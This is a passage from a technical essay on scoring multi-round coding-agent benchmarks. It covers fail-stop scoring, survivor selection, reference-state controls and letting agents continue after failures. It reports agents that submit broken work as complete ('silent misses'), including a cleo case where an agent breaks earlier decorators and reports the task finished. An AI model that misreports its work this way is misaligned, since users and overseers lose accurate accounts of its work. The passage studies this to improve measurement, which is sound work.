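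A designer can measure random errors by running the tests on the reference state many times. If about 150 independent runs produce no false failures, the designer can be 95% confident that the false-failure rate is below 2%. Overly strict tests have to be found by human reviewers, who should start with the rounds that no attempt has passed. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited a set of training tasks and judged that the tests could reject correct work in 74% of the tasks that no attempt had solved, compared with 20% of those that some attempts had solved.

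### When the tests miss a defect

Tests can also pass incorrect work. Suppose the round 5 tests for dpipe check the new checksums but not whether the old sidecar files are gone. An agent that leaves those files in place passes round 5, then fails round 10, when the tests compare the full contents of a directory and find the extra files. The agent scores 9/15 instead of 4/15, and anyone looking for the cause will start with its work on round 10, which may be correct. If no later test checks for the files, the agent can finish with a perfect score.

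A cumulative verifier gives only limited protection against this, because it repeats the old checks in every round, and a check that missed the leftover files in round 5 will miss them again in round 6. Usually the defect is found only when a new check happens to test the same behaviour, which may take many rounds.

Missed defects seem to be common. *SWE-ABS* (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 solutions that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, all from agents near the top of the benchmark's leaderboard. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. Some of those rejections may be wrong, since a stricter test can also reject correct work. The study of training tasks found that 26.1% of the passing solutions it examined were wrong, counting only clear cases.

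*Veritas* (2026) used a simpler check that a designer could copy. It removed one piece from the correct solution to each of 106 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark and ran the tests on what was left. In 36 of the tasks, at least one incomplete version still got full marks. EvoCode-Bench already has a separate solution script for each round, so its designers could delete one change at a time and see which incomplete solutions still pass the tests. To learn how long each defect goes undetected, they would also need to run the later rounds' tests.

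One kind of error lowers the score and the other raises it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A careful agent loses rounds when the scoring rejects an unusual but valid choice, and a careless agent may get credit for rounds it didn't earn. If both kinds of error are common, the ranking can be wrong even when the average score looks about right.

### Why the pass rate falls and the conditional pass rate rises

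In EvoCode-Bench, the pooled pass rate falls from 46.7% at round 1 to 21.3% at round 5. Under fail-stop scoring, a trial that has ended can't pass any later round, so the pass rate for a fixed set of tasks can never rise. Even if the hazard, the chance that a trial still running fails, were the same at every round, the pass rate would keep falling. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show that later rounds are harder or that the agents' code gets worse.

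The *conditional pass rate* is more informative. It is the share of trials that pass a round among those that passed every earlier round. The table shows this rate for the first five rounds, which every task has, based on figures that Shen and colleagues published. These figures count only the best of four attempts, so each trial in the table is one agent's longest run on one task.

| Round | Cases that reached it | Cases that passed it | Share of all 338 cases | Conditional pass rate |
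|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 338 | 158 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| 2 | 158 | 123 | 36.4% | 77.8% |
| 3 | 123 | 91 | 26.9% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 91 | 77 | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| 5 | 77 | 72 | 21.3% | 93.5% |

Agents that reached round 5 nearly always passed it. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only five failures at round 5 and the cases share the same 26 tasks, but the rates don't show a steady decline.

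The table stops at round 5 because shorter tasks start to drop out after that. The published pass rate rises from 15.8% at round 8 to 17.3% at round 9, which would be impossible if both rounds covered the same tasks, but 17 tasks have a round 8 and only 12 have a round 9.

The table also doesn't establish that the rounds get easier, because the pooled conditional pass rate can rise even when every round is equally hard. Suppose half the agents pass each round with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.5. The weak agents drop out quickly, so strong ones make up more and more of those remaining, and the pooled rate rises from 73% in the first round to 79%, 85%, 89% and 92% in the next four. This is *survivor selection*. Differences between tasks cause it too, because most trials on hard tasks end early, so mainly easy tasks remain in later rounds.

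The debate over time horizons has involved a similar mistake. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, plots an agent's chance of completing a task against the time a human needs for it. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents have a constant hazard for each minute of human work, then concluded in 2026 that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of the usual shapes can't support the later conclusion. A curve that seems to show a falling hazard can come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even a rising one, if some tasks are harder than others.

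Running the same task more than once helps to separate these explanations. If tasks differ a lot in difficulty, two runs of one task will tend to have the same result, and how often they agree indicates how much of the apparent fall in the hazard is due to selection. Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard falls within a task. Zhao found some evidence that it rises for the five strongest models in the older of two data sets, but this depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data.

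One of these assumptions is that a long task behaves like a short one that has gone on for longer. It is needed because METR's data contain each task at only one length. A multi-round benchmark doesn't need this assumption, because it tests the same artefact after every round. With enough attempts at each task, a designer could estimate how the hazard changes for one agent on one task, which removes most of the selection. Four attempts are too few for a good estimate. A designer can also find out how hard a round is by starting every agent from the same reference state.

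The same selection means that weak agents' records show few failures from keeping superseded behaviour, since these agents seldom reach a round that reverses earlier behaviour. Shen and colleagues found that 19.1% of top-tier agents' first failures came in the last fifth of the task, so strong agents will have more of the kinds of failure that occur late.

A designer could compare agents more fairly by dividing each agent's stale failures by the number of reversal rounds it attempted, rather than by its total failures. An agent that attempted no reversal rounds would then have no rate, which is better than a zero that looks like a good result.

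### Best of four and all of four

MT@4 uses the best of four attempts at each task, which can make an unreliable agent look good. For an agent with a 10% hazard on a 15-round task, a single attempt scores 0.48 on average, but the best of four independent attempts averages 0.86. In practice the gain is often smaller, because an agent may fail some tasks on every attempt. The average score is a better guide for someone who plans to run the agent once, and anyone can calculate it from the per-attempt results that Shen and colleagues released.

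The paper also reports how often all four attempts were still valid. At round 1, at least one attempt passed in 46.7% of cases and all four passed in 31.4%. Dividing the second number by the first gives a reliability ratio of 67%. By round 3, at least one attempt was still valid in 26.9% of cases and all four in only 7.7%, a ratio of 29%. At round 5 the ratio was 20%, and all four attempts were still valid in only about 4% of cases.

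The ratio would fall in later rounds even if nothing about the agent changed, so it doesn't establish Shen and colleagues' conclusion that agents become less consistent. If each attempt has a 95% chance of passing each round, independent of other attempts and rounds, the ratio is 81% at round 1 and 36% at round 5. It falls because each attempt has had more chances to fail by round 5, and a set of four fails if any one attempt does.

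A designer could test whether consistency really declines by checking how often the attempts that reached a given round agree on that round alone. This needs at least two surviving attempts at the same task, so running more than four would help. The ratio is still a useful warning that an agent which got through five rounds once will often fail if run again on the same requests.

### Mistakes fixed before the round ends

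Since an agent can repair its work freely until it submits, its hazard combines two different abilities. If m is the chance that an agent makes a serious mistake in a round, and c is the chance that it fixes the mistake before submitting, then

h = m × (1 − c)

An agent that makes mistakes in 20% of rounds and fixes half of them has the same 10% hazard as one that makes mistakes in 10% of rounds and fixes none. The score doesn't distinguish the two agents, although they would probably behave quite differently with less time or no way to run the code.

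Agents fix some of their mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models to find the first mistake in each of 1,122 runs. Of these runs, 69.5% never recovered to solve the task, but the rest did.

An agent can run tests and still miss a mistake. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions that passed those tests still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. The agents were mostly testing what they had built, which doesn't always match the request.

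The benchmark's logs can show some of this hidden work. Shen and colleagues compared trials at the same round and found that failing trials produced 1.1 to 3.1 times as many output tokens as passing ones. A bad codebase might cause both the extra output and the failure, so the ratio doesn't measure how many mistakes the agents fixed. To count these repairs, a designer could save a copy of the artefact each time the agent runs its own tests, then run the hidden tests on the copies after the trial. If an earlier copy fails a test that passed in the previous round and the submitted version passes it, the agent repaired its own regression.

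## Checking whether the task or the inherited work caused a failure

If an agent fails round 10 of dpipe, a designer can give it the same request on a reference state to try to find out whether its code from the first nine rounds caused the failure. If the agent fails there too, its earlier code probably isn't the main problem.

### Starting each round on known-good code

EvoCode-Bench has a second score, SR (single-round), based on this control. To test round 10 of dpipe, Harbor starts the agent on the reference state for round 9 and sends it the round 10 request. Shen and colleagues call this fast-forwarding. The agent gets one attempt at each of the benchmark's 227 rounds, and SR is the percentage it passes.

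For 12 of the 13 agents, SR is 22 to 40 points higher than MT@4. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on SR, with 78.9, but third on MT@4, with 44.0. Shen and colleagues present these results as evidence that handling single requests well is a different skill from maintaining one's own code.

The change in order is weak evidence for that. Opus 4.6 leads Opus 4.7 on SR by 2.2 points, or five of 227 rounds. Each round was attempted only once, so a second run could easily reverse their order. Apart from Opus 4.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the two scores rank the agents in the same order, except that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus, which are about a point apart on both scores, swap places.

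MiMo-V2.5-Pro is the only agent whose SR (7.9) is lower than its MT@4 (17.3). Shen and colleagues attribute this mainly to its many failures in round 1. But an agent that fails round 1 fails the whole task, so those failures lower MT@4. They can have little effect on SR, because only 26 of the 227 rounds it covers are first rounds. MiMo completed three whole tasks on its own code but passed only about 18 single rounds on known-good code, while Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, with a similar MT@4, passed about 106. A technical fault in MiMo's single-round runs seems at least as likely as a real weakness. MiMo was the only model the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers, though nothing in the paper shows that this caused a problem.

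### How much of the gap is arithmetic

Shen and colleagues conclude that the state of the agent's own code causes much of the drop from SR to MT@4. But SR counts each pass separately, while MT@4 requires an unbroken run of passes, which is harder to achieve even if the inherited code does no harm.

Suppose an agent passes 77% of rounds regardless of whose code it starts from. On a nine-round task, which is about the average length, a single fail-stop attempt would score 34 on average. MT@4 takes the best of four attempts, and how much this helps depends on why the agent fails. If it always fails the same rounds, all four attempts stop at the same round and MT@4 still averages 34. If its failures are random and independent, the best of four attempts averages 70.

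The table repeats this calculation for five agents, using each one's SR as its chance of passing any round.

| Agent | SR | Expected MT@4, same rounds always fail | Expected MT@4, random failures | Actual MT@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 34 | 70 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4 | 30 | 64 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 37 | 74 | 44.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9 | 19 | 45 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.1 | 9 | 23 | 4.6 |

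The first four agents score between the two estimates, so their gaps could arise without any harm from inherited code. Qwen3.5-397B scores below both. Its own code might be lowering its score, but the hard first rounds are a simpler explanation. Inherited code could still be lowering scores for any of these agents, but we can't tell by how much from the gap.

The fail-stop rule also limits how inherited code could cause harm. An agent reaches a round only if its artefact passed every test for the previous one, so any harm has to come from code that works but is hard to change, or from defects that the tests missed. Shen and colleagues illustrate the difference between the scores with round 10 of dpipe, where they say the result of an agent working on its own code also depends on whether it removed the old sidecar files and kept the lineage records consistent. The tests for round 9 should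 cover both, and the agent has to pass them to reach round 10.

Shen and colleagues also compare the scores round by round. SR stays between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8, while the pass rate used to calculate MT@4 keeps falling, and the gap grows from 33 points at round 5 to 41 points at round 8. SR's stability is useful evidence that later requests are not much harder in themselves. The widening gap is weak evidence that inherited work causes failures, because SR counts single passes and the other rate counts unbroken runs. A better comparison would use the conditional pass rate, which was 74–94% in rounds 3 to 5. That is higher than SR, but only the stronger agents and easier tasks reached those rounds.

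The two scores differ in other ways too:

- **Number of attempts.** The agent gets four attempts at each task for MT@4 but only one at each round for SR. This should make the gap smaller. Shen and colleagues point out that MT@4 is the higher of the two at round 1 and the lower from round 2 onward, and they infer that the state of the code then outweighs the extra attempts. The need for two passes in a row could produce the same reversal.
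- **Conversation history.** In a multi-round trial, the agent has its whole conversation with the user, which can remind it of old requirements or distract it. In a single-round test, it presumably starts a new one. Sixteen of the 26 tasks have short follow-up requests that rely on what the user said earlier, so a new conversation could make these rounds harder.
- **Weighting.** SR counts every round equally, so a 15-round task has three times the weight of a 5-round one. MT@4 counts every task equally.

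### Were 57% of the failures solvable?

Shen and colleagues make a more direct claim about inherited code. They report that, of 21,234 failed rounds in the multi-round records, the same agent could solve 12,111 (57.0%) from a reference state. This would be quite strong evidence that the agents' own code was at fault if the agents had attempted and failed these rounds.

Most of the 21,234 failures appear to be rounds that no agent attempted. A fail-stop trial can have only one real failure, and Shen and colleagues count 3,342 first failures elsewhere in the paper, about 16% of the total. The other 84% are probably zeros that the rule assigns after a trial has ended.

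The counts for single rounds support the same conclusion. In their analysis of token use, Shen and colleagues count 699 passes and 54 failures at round 6. Only about 700 runs could have reached round 7, because an agent must pass round 6 first, but the 57% analysis includes 2,931 failures at round 7.

This is an inference from the published counts, which aren't fully consistent. The records include resumed and partial runs, and some passes seem to appear more than once. For example, round 1 has 2,760 passes, although the experiment had only 1,352 full attempts. But duplicates alone are unlikely to explain why round 7 has about four times as many failures as runs that could have reached it.

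If a round never ran, there is no failure to explain. Testing whether the agent can solve that round from a reference state only measures SR again, which is 52–57% in most rounds. This analysis would therefore produce a figure of about 57% even if the agents' own code were as good as the reference.

The same problem affects the finding that the solvable share rises with depth, from 55.6% at round 3 to more than 80% beyond round 12. Only two tasks have more than 12 rounds, so the last figure mostly reflects how well agents do on the late rounds of those two. Shen and colleagues also report higher shares for rounds that correct earlier behaviour (73.5%) or reverse it (67.1%) than for rounds that add something (59.4%), but these figures probably also include rounds that never ran.

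Round 1 is the exception, because every trial attempts it. It is also the only round where both conditions start from the same code. When agents retried the 886 failed round 1 attempts in the single-round test, they solved 15.0%. Inherited work can't explain these successes, so they roughly indicate how often a second attempt succeeds by chance. That rate could well be higher in later rounds, which usually require less work than the first build.

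Shen and colleagues could get a better estimate from their released data, which include the result of every attempt at every round. For each round after the first that an agent actually attempted, they could compare its pass rate on its own code with its SR result for the same round. The agent's code was valid at the start of each of these rounds, so neither the later zeros nor the need for an unbroken run would affect the comparison. Differences in conversation history would remain.

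### The drop in SWE-Milestone

Deng and colleagues make a similar comparison and find a larger drop. In their independent setting, the agent gets each milestone as a separate task, on the project's own code. In the continuous setting, it works through all of a project's milestones on one codebase, where its mistakes remain. Scores are above 80% in the independent setting, while the best continuous score is 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The largest drop is in scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 93.2% independently and 21.1% continuously.

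The arithmetic of unbroken runs doesn't explain this drop, because every milestone gets its own score even if the agent failed the ones before it. The score combines two quantities:

- *Recall* is the share of the milestone's new tests that the agent made pass.
- *Precision* is (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1), where "fixed" is the number of new tests that now pass and "broken" is the number of old tests that no longer do.

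The milestone's score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Deng and colleagues average the scores within each project and then across the seven projects.

Suppose a milestone has 10 new tests, and the agent makes 8 of them pass without breaking anything. Its recall is 0.8, its precision is 1, and it scores 0.89. If 40 old tests fail, its precision falls to 9/49 and its score to 0.30. A milestone has on average about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones, so failures among the old tests can easily dominate the score.

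In the continuous setting, a test that the agent breaks at the second milestone seems to count against it again at the third and fourth, unless the agent fixes it. This scoring is reasonable for measuring the state of the whole codebase, but it means that a drop from 80% to 38% doesn't show that agents become less than half as good at new work. Deng and colleagues find that agents keep adding features at a fairly steady rate while the old failures build up.

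The high independent scores also result partly from how the researchers built the benchmark. They repeatedly had a strong agent attempt each milestone in isolation, then added missing details to the specifications until the best models reached 80–90%. This is a sensible way to make sure the tasks are solvable, and the researchers also ran each project from start to finish to look for gaps. But a specification that is clear to an agent reading the developers' code may still omit details that an agent reading its own code needs, such as the name of a function that the tests call.

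The working conditions differ as well. In the continuous setting, the agent works in one long session, fetches its tasks from a queue, and can't change a milestone after submitting it. Its software summarises older parts of the conversation when they no longer fit in its context window, so the agent may lose details. The comparison is good evidence that agents do much worse over a whole project than on separate milestones, but it can't show how much of the difference is due to broken code, awkward code or the long session.

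### The same round from two starting points

A fairer test gives the agent the same round twice, once on its own valid artefact and once on the reference state, and keeps everything else the same. For round 10 of dpipe, it could work like this:

1. Take a trial that passed rounds 1 to 9, and copy the container that Harbor saved after round 9.
2. Prepare a second container with the reference state for round 9.
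3. Run the round 9 tests on both to confirm that they are valid, and the round 10 tests to check that neither already does what the new request asks.
4. Start a new conversation in each container, with the same text of all ten requests.
5. Make the same number of attempts from each starting point, and compare the pass rates.

Neither container should include the hidden tests. When Cuadron and Gupta left the tests for earlier requests in the code, two models scored 4–5 points higher from both starting points, partly because the tests revealed names that later requests relied on.

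The same procedure can help to explain one particular failure, if the designer repeats the failed round several times from each starting point:

| On the agent's own artefact | On the reference state | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Usually passes | Usually passes | The original failure was bad luck, or the earlier conversation misled the agent |
| Usually fails | Usually passes | Something in the agent's own code makes the round harder |
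| Usually fails | Usually fails | The round is too hard for this agent, or its tests reject correct work |
| Usually passes | Usually fails | The agent finds its own design easier to extend than the reference |

To separate bad luck from the effect of the conversation, the designer could also repeat the round on the agent's own artefact with the original conversation restored.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison. The study took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes once on top of the developers' earlier work and once on top of their own, with a new conversation each time. The study covered five coding systems with two models each, and 1,996 pairs of attempts.

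At the first change, where both conditions start from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points. At later changes, agents completed the new request 5.6 points less often on their own code than in the other condition. The difference was 14.0 points when they also had to pass all the earlier tests. But about two-thirds of the agents' codebases failed at least one earlier test before the new request arrived, which can't happen under fail-stop scoring.

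The other third, the 647 pairs where the agent's own code had passed every earlier test, are the cases that matter for a fail-stop benchmark. In these pairs, agents met all the requirements 56.6% of the time on their own code and 54.3% of the time on the developers' code. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.9 points worse on their own code to 5.5 points better. On the new request alone, agents did 1.4 points worse on their own code (interval from 4.0 points worse to 1.1 better). Cuadron and Gupta, who tested longer sequences, also found only small differences between human-written and verified agent-written code.

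These results make it unlikely that valid agent-written code accounts for much of a 22–40 point gap, but they don't rule it out for EvoCode-Bench. The study followed only three changes in a row, and the developers' version of a typical change altered only 17 lines, far fewer than a round that builds most of a new program. Code that is slightly awkward after two small changes might be much worse after fourteen large ones.

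In one case from the study, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers had defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines its task involved. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. By the third change, the file also contained code from the project's later history that used `xrange`, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. A benchmark that inserts real project code into an agent's work can cause such failures even if the agent's own change was reasonable.

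*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) removes a feature from a project, has an agent write it again, and compares attempts at a follow-up request on the human and agent versions. *FeatureArc* (2026) labels each defect as carried forward from an earlier stage or introduced by a later edit. Labeling takes fewer resources than a second set of runs, but it can't show whether the agent would have passed if it had started from different code.

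The main drawback of the paired test is that it needs many attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 80% to 70%, a designer needs about 290 independent attempts from each starting point. Repeated attempts at the same few rounds provide less information than independent ones, so it is better to spread the attempts over many tasks. A benchmark with 26 tasks could detect a large effect of inherited code, but would probably miss an effect of a few percentage points.

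## Letting the agent carry on after a failure

Ending a trial at the first failure assumes that somebody notices it, but often nobody does when an agent is left to work alone. Suppose the agent forgets to stop writing dpipe's old sidecar files in round 5 but reports the round as done. The user sends round 6 as planned, and the agent builds on its mistake. Round 5 is a *silent miss*, a failed round that the agent reports as done and nobody flags. A fail-stop benchmark shows when the first silent miss happens but not what happens to the project afterwards, which someone who plans to leave an agent alone also needs to know.

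### Twenty requests with nobody checking

BOBA-Bench came out in November 2026 and measures this kind of unattended work. Cuadron and Gupta ran ten agents on the benchmark's 280 chains of 20 requests, and each agent made eight attempts at every chain. All ten used the same simple tool layer, mini-swe-agent, with models ranging from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5.5. Each request goes like this:

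1. The agent starts a new conversation with the specification and the project as it left it after the previous request. It doesn't know that the request belongs to a chain, or whether its earlier work passed.
2. It edits the code, runs whatever tests it likes, and submits.
3. A separate container runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones, except tests of behaviour that a later request replaced. It runs them on two copies of the project, the one the agent received and the one it submitted.
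4. The harness records the results, tells the agent nothing, and sends the next request.

Comparing the two copies shows where each failure came from. If a test of the new request fails, the agent missed part of the request. If an older test passed on the received copy and fails on the submitted one, the agent caused a regression. If an older test fails on both, the agent inherited the failure and didn't fix it.

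Cuadron and Gupta's software initially stopped each chain at its first regression. They later restarted those chains from the saved code and ran them to request 20. Every request begins a new conversation, so the agent had no way to notice the interruption. Other designers could extend their fail-stop trials in the same way if they saved the artefacts, but a benchmark that keeps one long conversation would need to have saved that too.

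One of the traced failures is from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, short annotations that turn a function into a command, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them correctly. Request 9 asked for a way to stack the decorators on one function. In its new conversation, the agent searched the project's history for older behaviour it should keep. It found that the decorators had been added only in the latest commit, which was its own work on request 8, and decided there was nothing to preserve. It redesigned the decorators so that two no longer worked alone, ran the tests it could see, and reported that it had finished. The hidden test for request 9 passed, but two tests from request 8 failed.

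### Most broken projects stay broken

On average, 51% of attempts ended with a project that passed every test in force after request 20, a measure Cuadron and Gupta call pass@1. Only 39% did so without missing a request or breaking a working test at any point, which they call strict pass@1. Strict pass@1 is in effect the completion rate that a fail-stop benchmark would report, because both exclude any attempt that fails along the way.

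The table gives both measures for six of the ten agents. The last two columns cover only each agent's first attempts.

| Agent | Valid at the end | Valid throughout | Broken chains that ended valid | Failing tests later repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 36 of 123 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 30 of 134 | 14% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 42 of 177 | 31% |
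| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 44 of 174 | 29% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 36 of 186 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 32 of 200 | 29% |

For every agent, the first measure is 10–15 points higher than the second. The difference comes from chains that broke and were valid again by request 20, a recovery that fail-stop scoring does not measure.

Agents still usually failed to recover. Of the 2,800 first attempts, 1,697 broke at some point, and only 360 of those (21%) passed everything at the end. Depending on the agent, 14–33% of failed tests ever passed again, usually within one or two requests, and a mistake that lasted longer than that generally stayed in the code.

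Since nobody told the agents about their failures, they must have either found the mistakes themselves or removed them by accident while working on something else. The test results don't show which. A chain can also become valid without repair if a later request withdraws the requirement the agent had missed, so the 10–15 points may slightly overstate how much the agents fixed. EvoWeb reports similar recoveries in web applications, again without feedback to the agent. When Nukrai and colleagues re-ran tests that had failed earlier, 21% passed in full and another 8% in part.

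Agents also fail differently in the extra rounds. In BOBA-Bench, 44% of first failures included a regression, but only 21% of later failures did. In most later failures, the agent missed the new request. A benchmark that stops at the first failure would therefore overestimate the share of regressions in a project that continues. These figures differ a lot from those of Shen and colleagues, who attributed nearly nine in ten failures to missed requirements. Their tasks start with a large build from nothing, so an agent has more to miss and less to break. A language model also assigned their labels, whereas Cuadron and Gupta got the 44% and 21% directly from the tests.

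The two measures rank these agents in nearly the same order. Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 lead on both, and Opus 4.8 comes last on both. GPT-6 Astra is third by the final state of its projects and fifth by unbroken chains, but the scores in the middle of the table are too close for that difference to mean much. The recovery that fail-stop scoring misses therefore matters mainly to someone who wants to know how often an unattended project will end up working.

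Stopping at the first failure would also have saved less than it does in EvoCode-Bench, where even the longest attempts covered only about a third of the rounds. The rate of first failures that Cuadron and Gupta measured implies that fail-stop trials would have covered about 77% of the requests for Opus 5.5 and 59% for Opus 4.8, with fail-stop scores of about 0.76 and 0.56. Cost is a good reason to stop early when agents fail early, but a weaker one when they usually get more than halfway.

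### Separating old damage from new difficulty

BOBA-Bench's headline result is that agents complete 95% of requests one at a time but only 51% of chains. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each request, regardless of earlier results, would pass 20 in a row only 36% of the time, so this drop doesn't show that mistakes make later work harder. The 51% is higher because agents recover in some chains after failing a request.

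The evidence that mistakes harm later work comes from controlled comparisons. These address Shen and colleagues' objection that a failure after the first could have several causes.

The first comparison tests whether agents' code is hard to build on even when it is correct. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on the developers' code and on the agent's own code, after checking that both passed every test so far. To produce its own version, the agent could retry each request until its code passed. Across 11 models, results on the agent's own code ranged from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, averaging 1 point worse. The comparison favours projects that agents handle well, because it leaves out places where an agent never produced a passing version. Still, it suggests that correct agent code is nearly as good a starting point as the developers' code.

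The second comparison covers the request that follows a silent miss and counts only that request's own tests, so inherited failures don't affect the result. Five models failed the next request 22–30% of the time after a miss, compared with 4–17% after a pass at similar positions in the chain.

Part of that gap could arise because misses happen in difficult stretches of a project, where one hard request may well follow another. Some requests are clearly harder than others. When two agents both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed on the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% if the positions had been unrelated.

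To deal with this, Cuadron and Gupta had three of the models retry the same requests from the developers' code:

| Agent | Failure rate after its own miss | Failure rate on the developers' code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

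The agents failed 9–19 points less often on the developers' code. Harder requests therefore explain about half of the original gap for Fable 5, more than a third for GPT-6 Astra, and none of it for Kimi K3. The rest seems to come mostly from the earlier mistake, since authorship alone made little difference in the first comparison. The interval for Fable 5 includes zero, so the effect for that model is uncertain.

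The conditions weren't identical. The attempts after a miss continued the agent's old conversation, while the attempts on the developers' code began a new one. Starting a new conversation on the same broken code changed the failure rate by between −1 and +4 points in the three models tested, so the new conversation probably isn't the explanation. Fable 5 and Kimi K3 also ran with different reasoning settings in the two conditions. Each request had only two attempts on the developers' code.

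A later test can also fail because it relies on the piece that the agent missed, even if the agent built the new feature properly. The differences were still 14–26 points when the new request didn't touch the code of the missed one, which suggests that this reliance doesn't fully explain them, but the intervals are very wide. Cuadron and Gupta also removed 14 chains in which agents failed a hidden test on their own code but passed it on the developers' code, because the test depended on details of the developers' code that weren't in the specification. A benchmark that lets agents carry on after failures needs this kind of check, or it will count correct code as a failure when it differs from the developers' code.

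These results support both sides of the argument about stopping. Shen and colleagues are right that a failure in round 6 after a failure in round 5 isn't a clean measure of how well the agent handles round 6. The earlier mistake can raise the failure rate enough to distort a comparison between agents. But the experiments also give a rough estimate of that distortion, which fail-stop trials could not have produced.

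The distortion may be larger in other benchmarks. BOBA-Bench requests are mostly small, with a median of 73 changed lines in the developers' version. In a typical chain, the longest series of requests that build on one another has only six links. In a tightly connected task like dpipe, where nearly everything passes through the manifest, one mistake could do more damage.

A designer can benefit from letting the agent carry on without running all of these experiments. Running the tests on both the copy the agent received and the copy it submitted is cheap, and it prevents the most common misreading, which is to blame a round for failures it inherited. In BOBA-Bench, 27% of all requests ended with at least one test failing, but in 18% of all requests the only failures were inherited. Without the comparison, a designer would blame about two-thirds of the failed requests on the wrong round. Cuadron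 and Gupta estimate that one run of the hidden tests costs about a tenth of a cent, while an attempt at a chain in their earlier experiments cost $9–22 in model fees.

### Old and new failures in two other benchmarks

SlopCodeBench and SWE-Milestone also let the agent continue after a failure, but neither compares broken code with working code that an agent wrote. Both tested models that are now well behind the best.

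Orlanski and colleagues score each of SlopCodeBench's 196 checkpoints in more than one way. A checkpoint is strictly correct if it passes every test, and correct in isolation if it passes every test not inherited from earlier checkpoints. A third, looser score covers only the core behaviour that the specification states or shows. The best agent, GPT-5.5, got 29 checkpoints (14.8%) strictly correct and 55 (28.1%) correct in isolation. In the 26 that were correct only in isolation, it passed all the new tests and failed only on older behaviour. Its core score was much higher, at 66.8%, so it often got the main feature working but missed something in the error handling or less obvious cases.

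The isolated score is useful and takes little work to compute, so any designer who lets the agent continue after a failure should report something like it. It leaves inherited failures out of the count, but the agent still had to work in the code that caused them. A low isolated score late in a problem could therefore reflect old mistakes, untidy code or a harder checkpoint. No agent solved any of the 36 problems from start to finish.

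When a test that used to pass begins to fail in SWE-Milestone, Deng and colleagues trace it through the later milestones until it passes again or the trial ends. They did this for Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code. As a project went on, inherited failures and tests that could no longer run made up a growing share of the record. They call this a snowball effect, in which errors pile up faster than the agent can fix them.

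A second model reviewed where each series of failures began and attributed about 57% of the recorded events to logic errors, in which the agent changed the right thing but wrote a bug. In 17% of all events, a logic error left a later test unable to run. Carrying on after such a failure costs as much as after any other but yields much less information. To save money, a designer could stop only the trials in which the program no longer builds or its tests no longer run.

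The snowball effect only partly fits the BOBA-Bench results. Agents fail at a fairly steady rate throughout the chain while their project is unbroken, and more often once something has broken. When the code contains three or more failed requests, Opus 5.5's success rate on the next request falls from 96.5% to 78.1%, although the requests it faces at that point may also be harder. Harder late milestones probably don't explain the snowball effect in SWE-Milestone. When Deng and colleagues gave agents each milestone separately, on the project's own code, the total score kept rising at a nearly steady rate, while in the continuous runs it levelled off. That comparison can't separate the effect of broken code from that of the long session.

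### Scoring for users with different patience

EvoWeb, from October 2026, calculates the score for every level of patience a user might have, so it doesn't have to choose between stopping and carrying on. Nukrai and colleagues tested 14 models on 32 web applications with ten requests each. After a follow-up request, a browser agent carries out five tests: three cover the new feature, one checks that it works with an older feature, and one repeats a test from an earlier request. Each test scores 0, ½ or 1, and the accuracy of request r, written a_r, is the average of its test scores.

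A user with threshold t stops after the first request that scores below t. Let g_r(t) be 1 if the user reaches request r, which means that every earlier request scored at least t, and 0 otherwise. With R requests, the credit for that user is

Q(t) = (1/R) × [g_1(t)·a_1 + g_2(t)·a_2 + … + g_R(t)·a_R]

A second measure, S(t), counts the requests from the beginning that score at least t in an unbroken run:

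S(t) = the sum over r of g_r(t) × [1 if a_r ≥ t, otherwise 0]

(This S(t) is a number of requests, unlike the fail-stop score S, which is a share.) The main score averages Q over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and a companion score does the same for S:

Grade = ∫₀¹ Q(t) dt

Survival = ∫₀¹ S(t) dt

Nobody has to calculate the integral directly. Request r is reached by every user whose threshold is no higher than the worst score so far. If m_(r−1) is the lowest accuracy among the requests before r, with m_0 = 1, those users make up a share m_(r−1) of the range, so

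Grade = (1/R) × [a_1·m_0 + a_2·m_1 + … + a_R·m_(R−1)]

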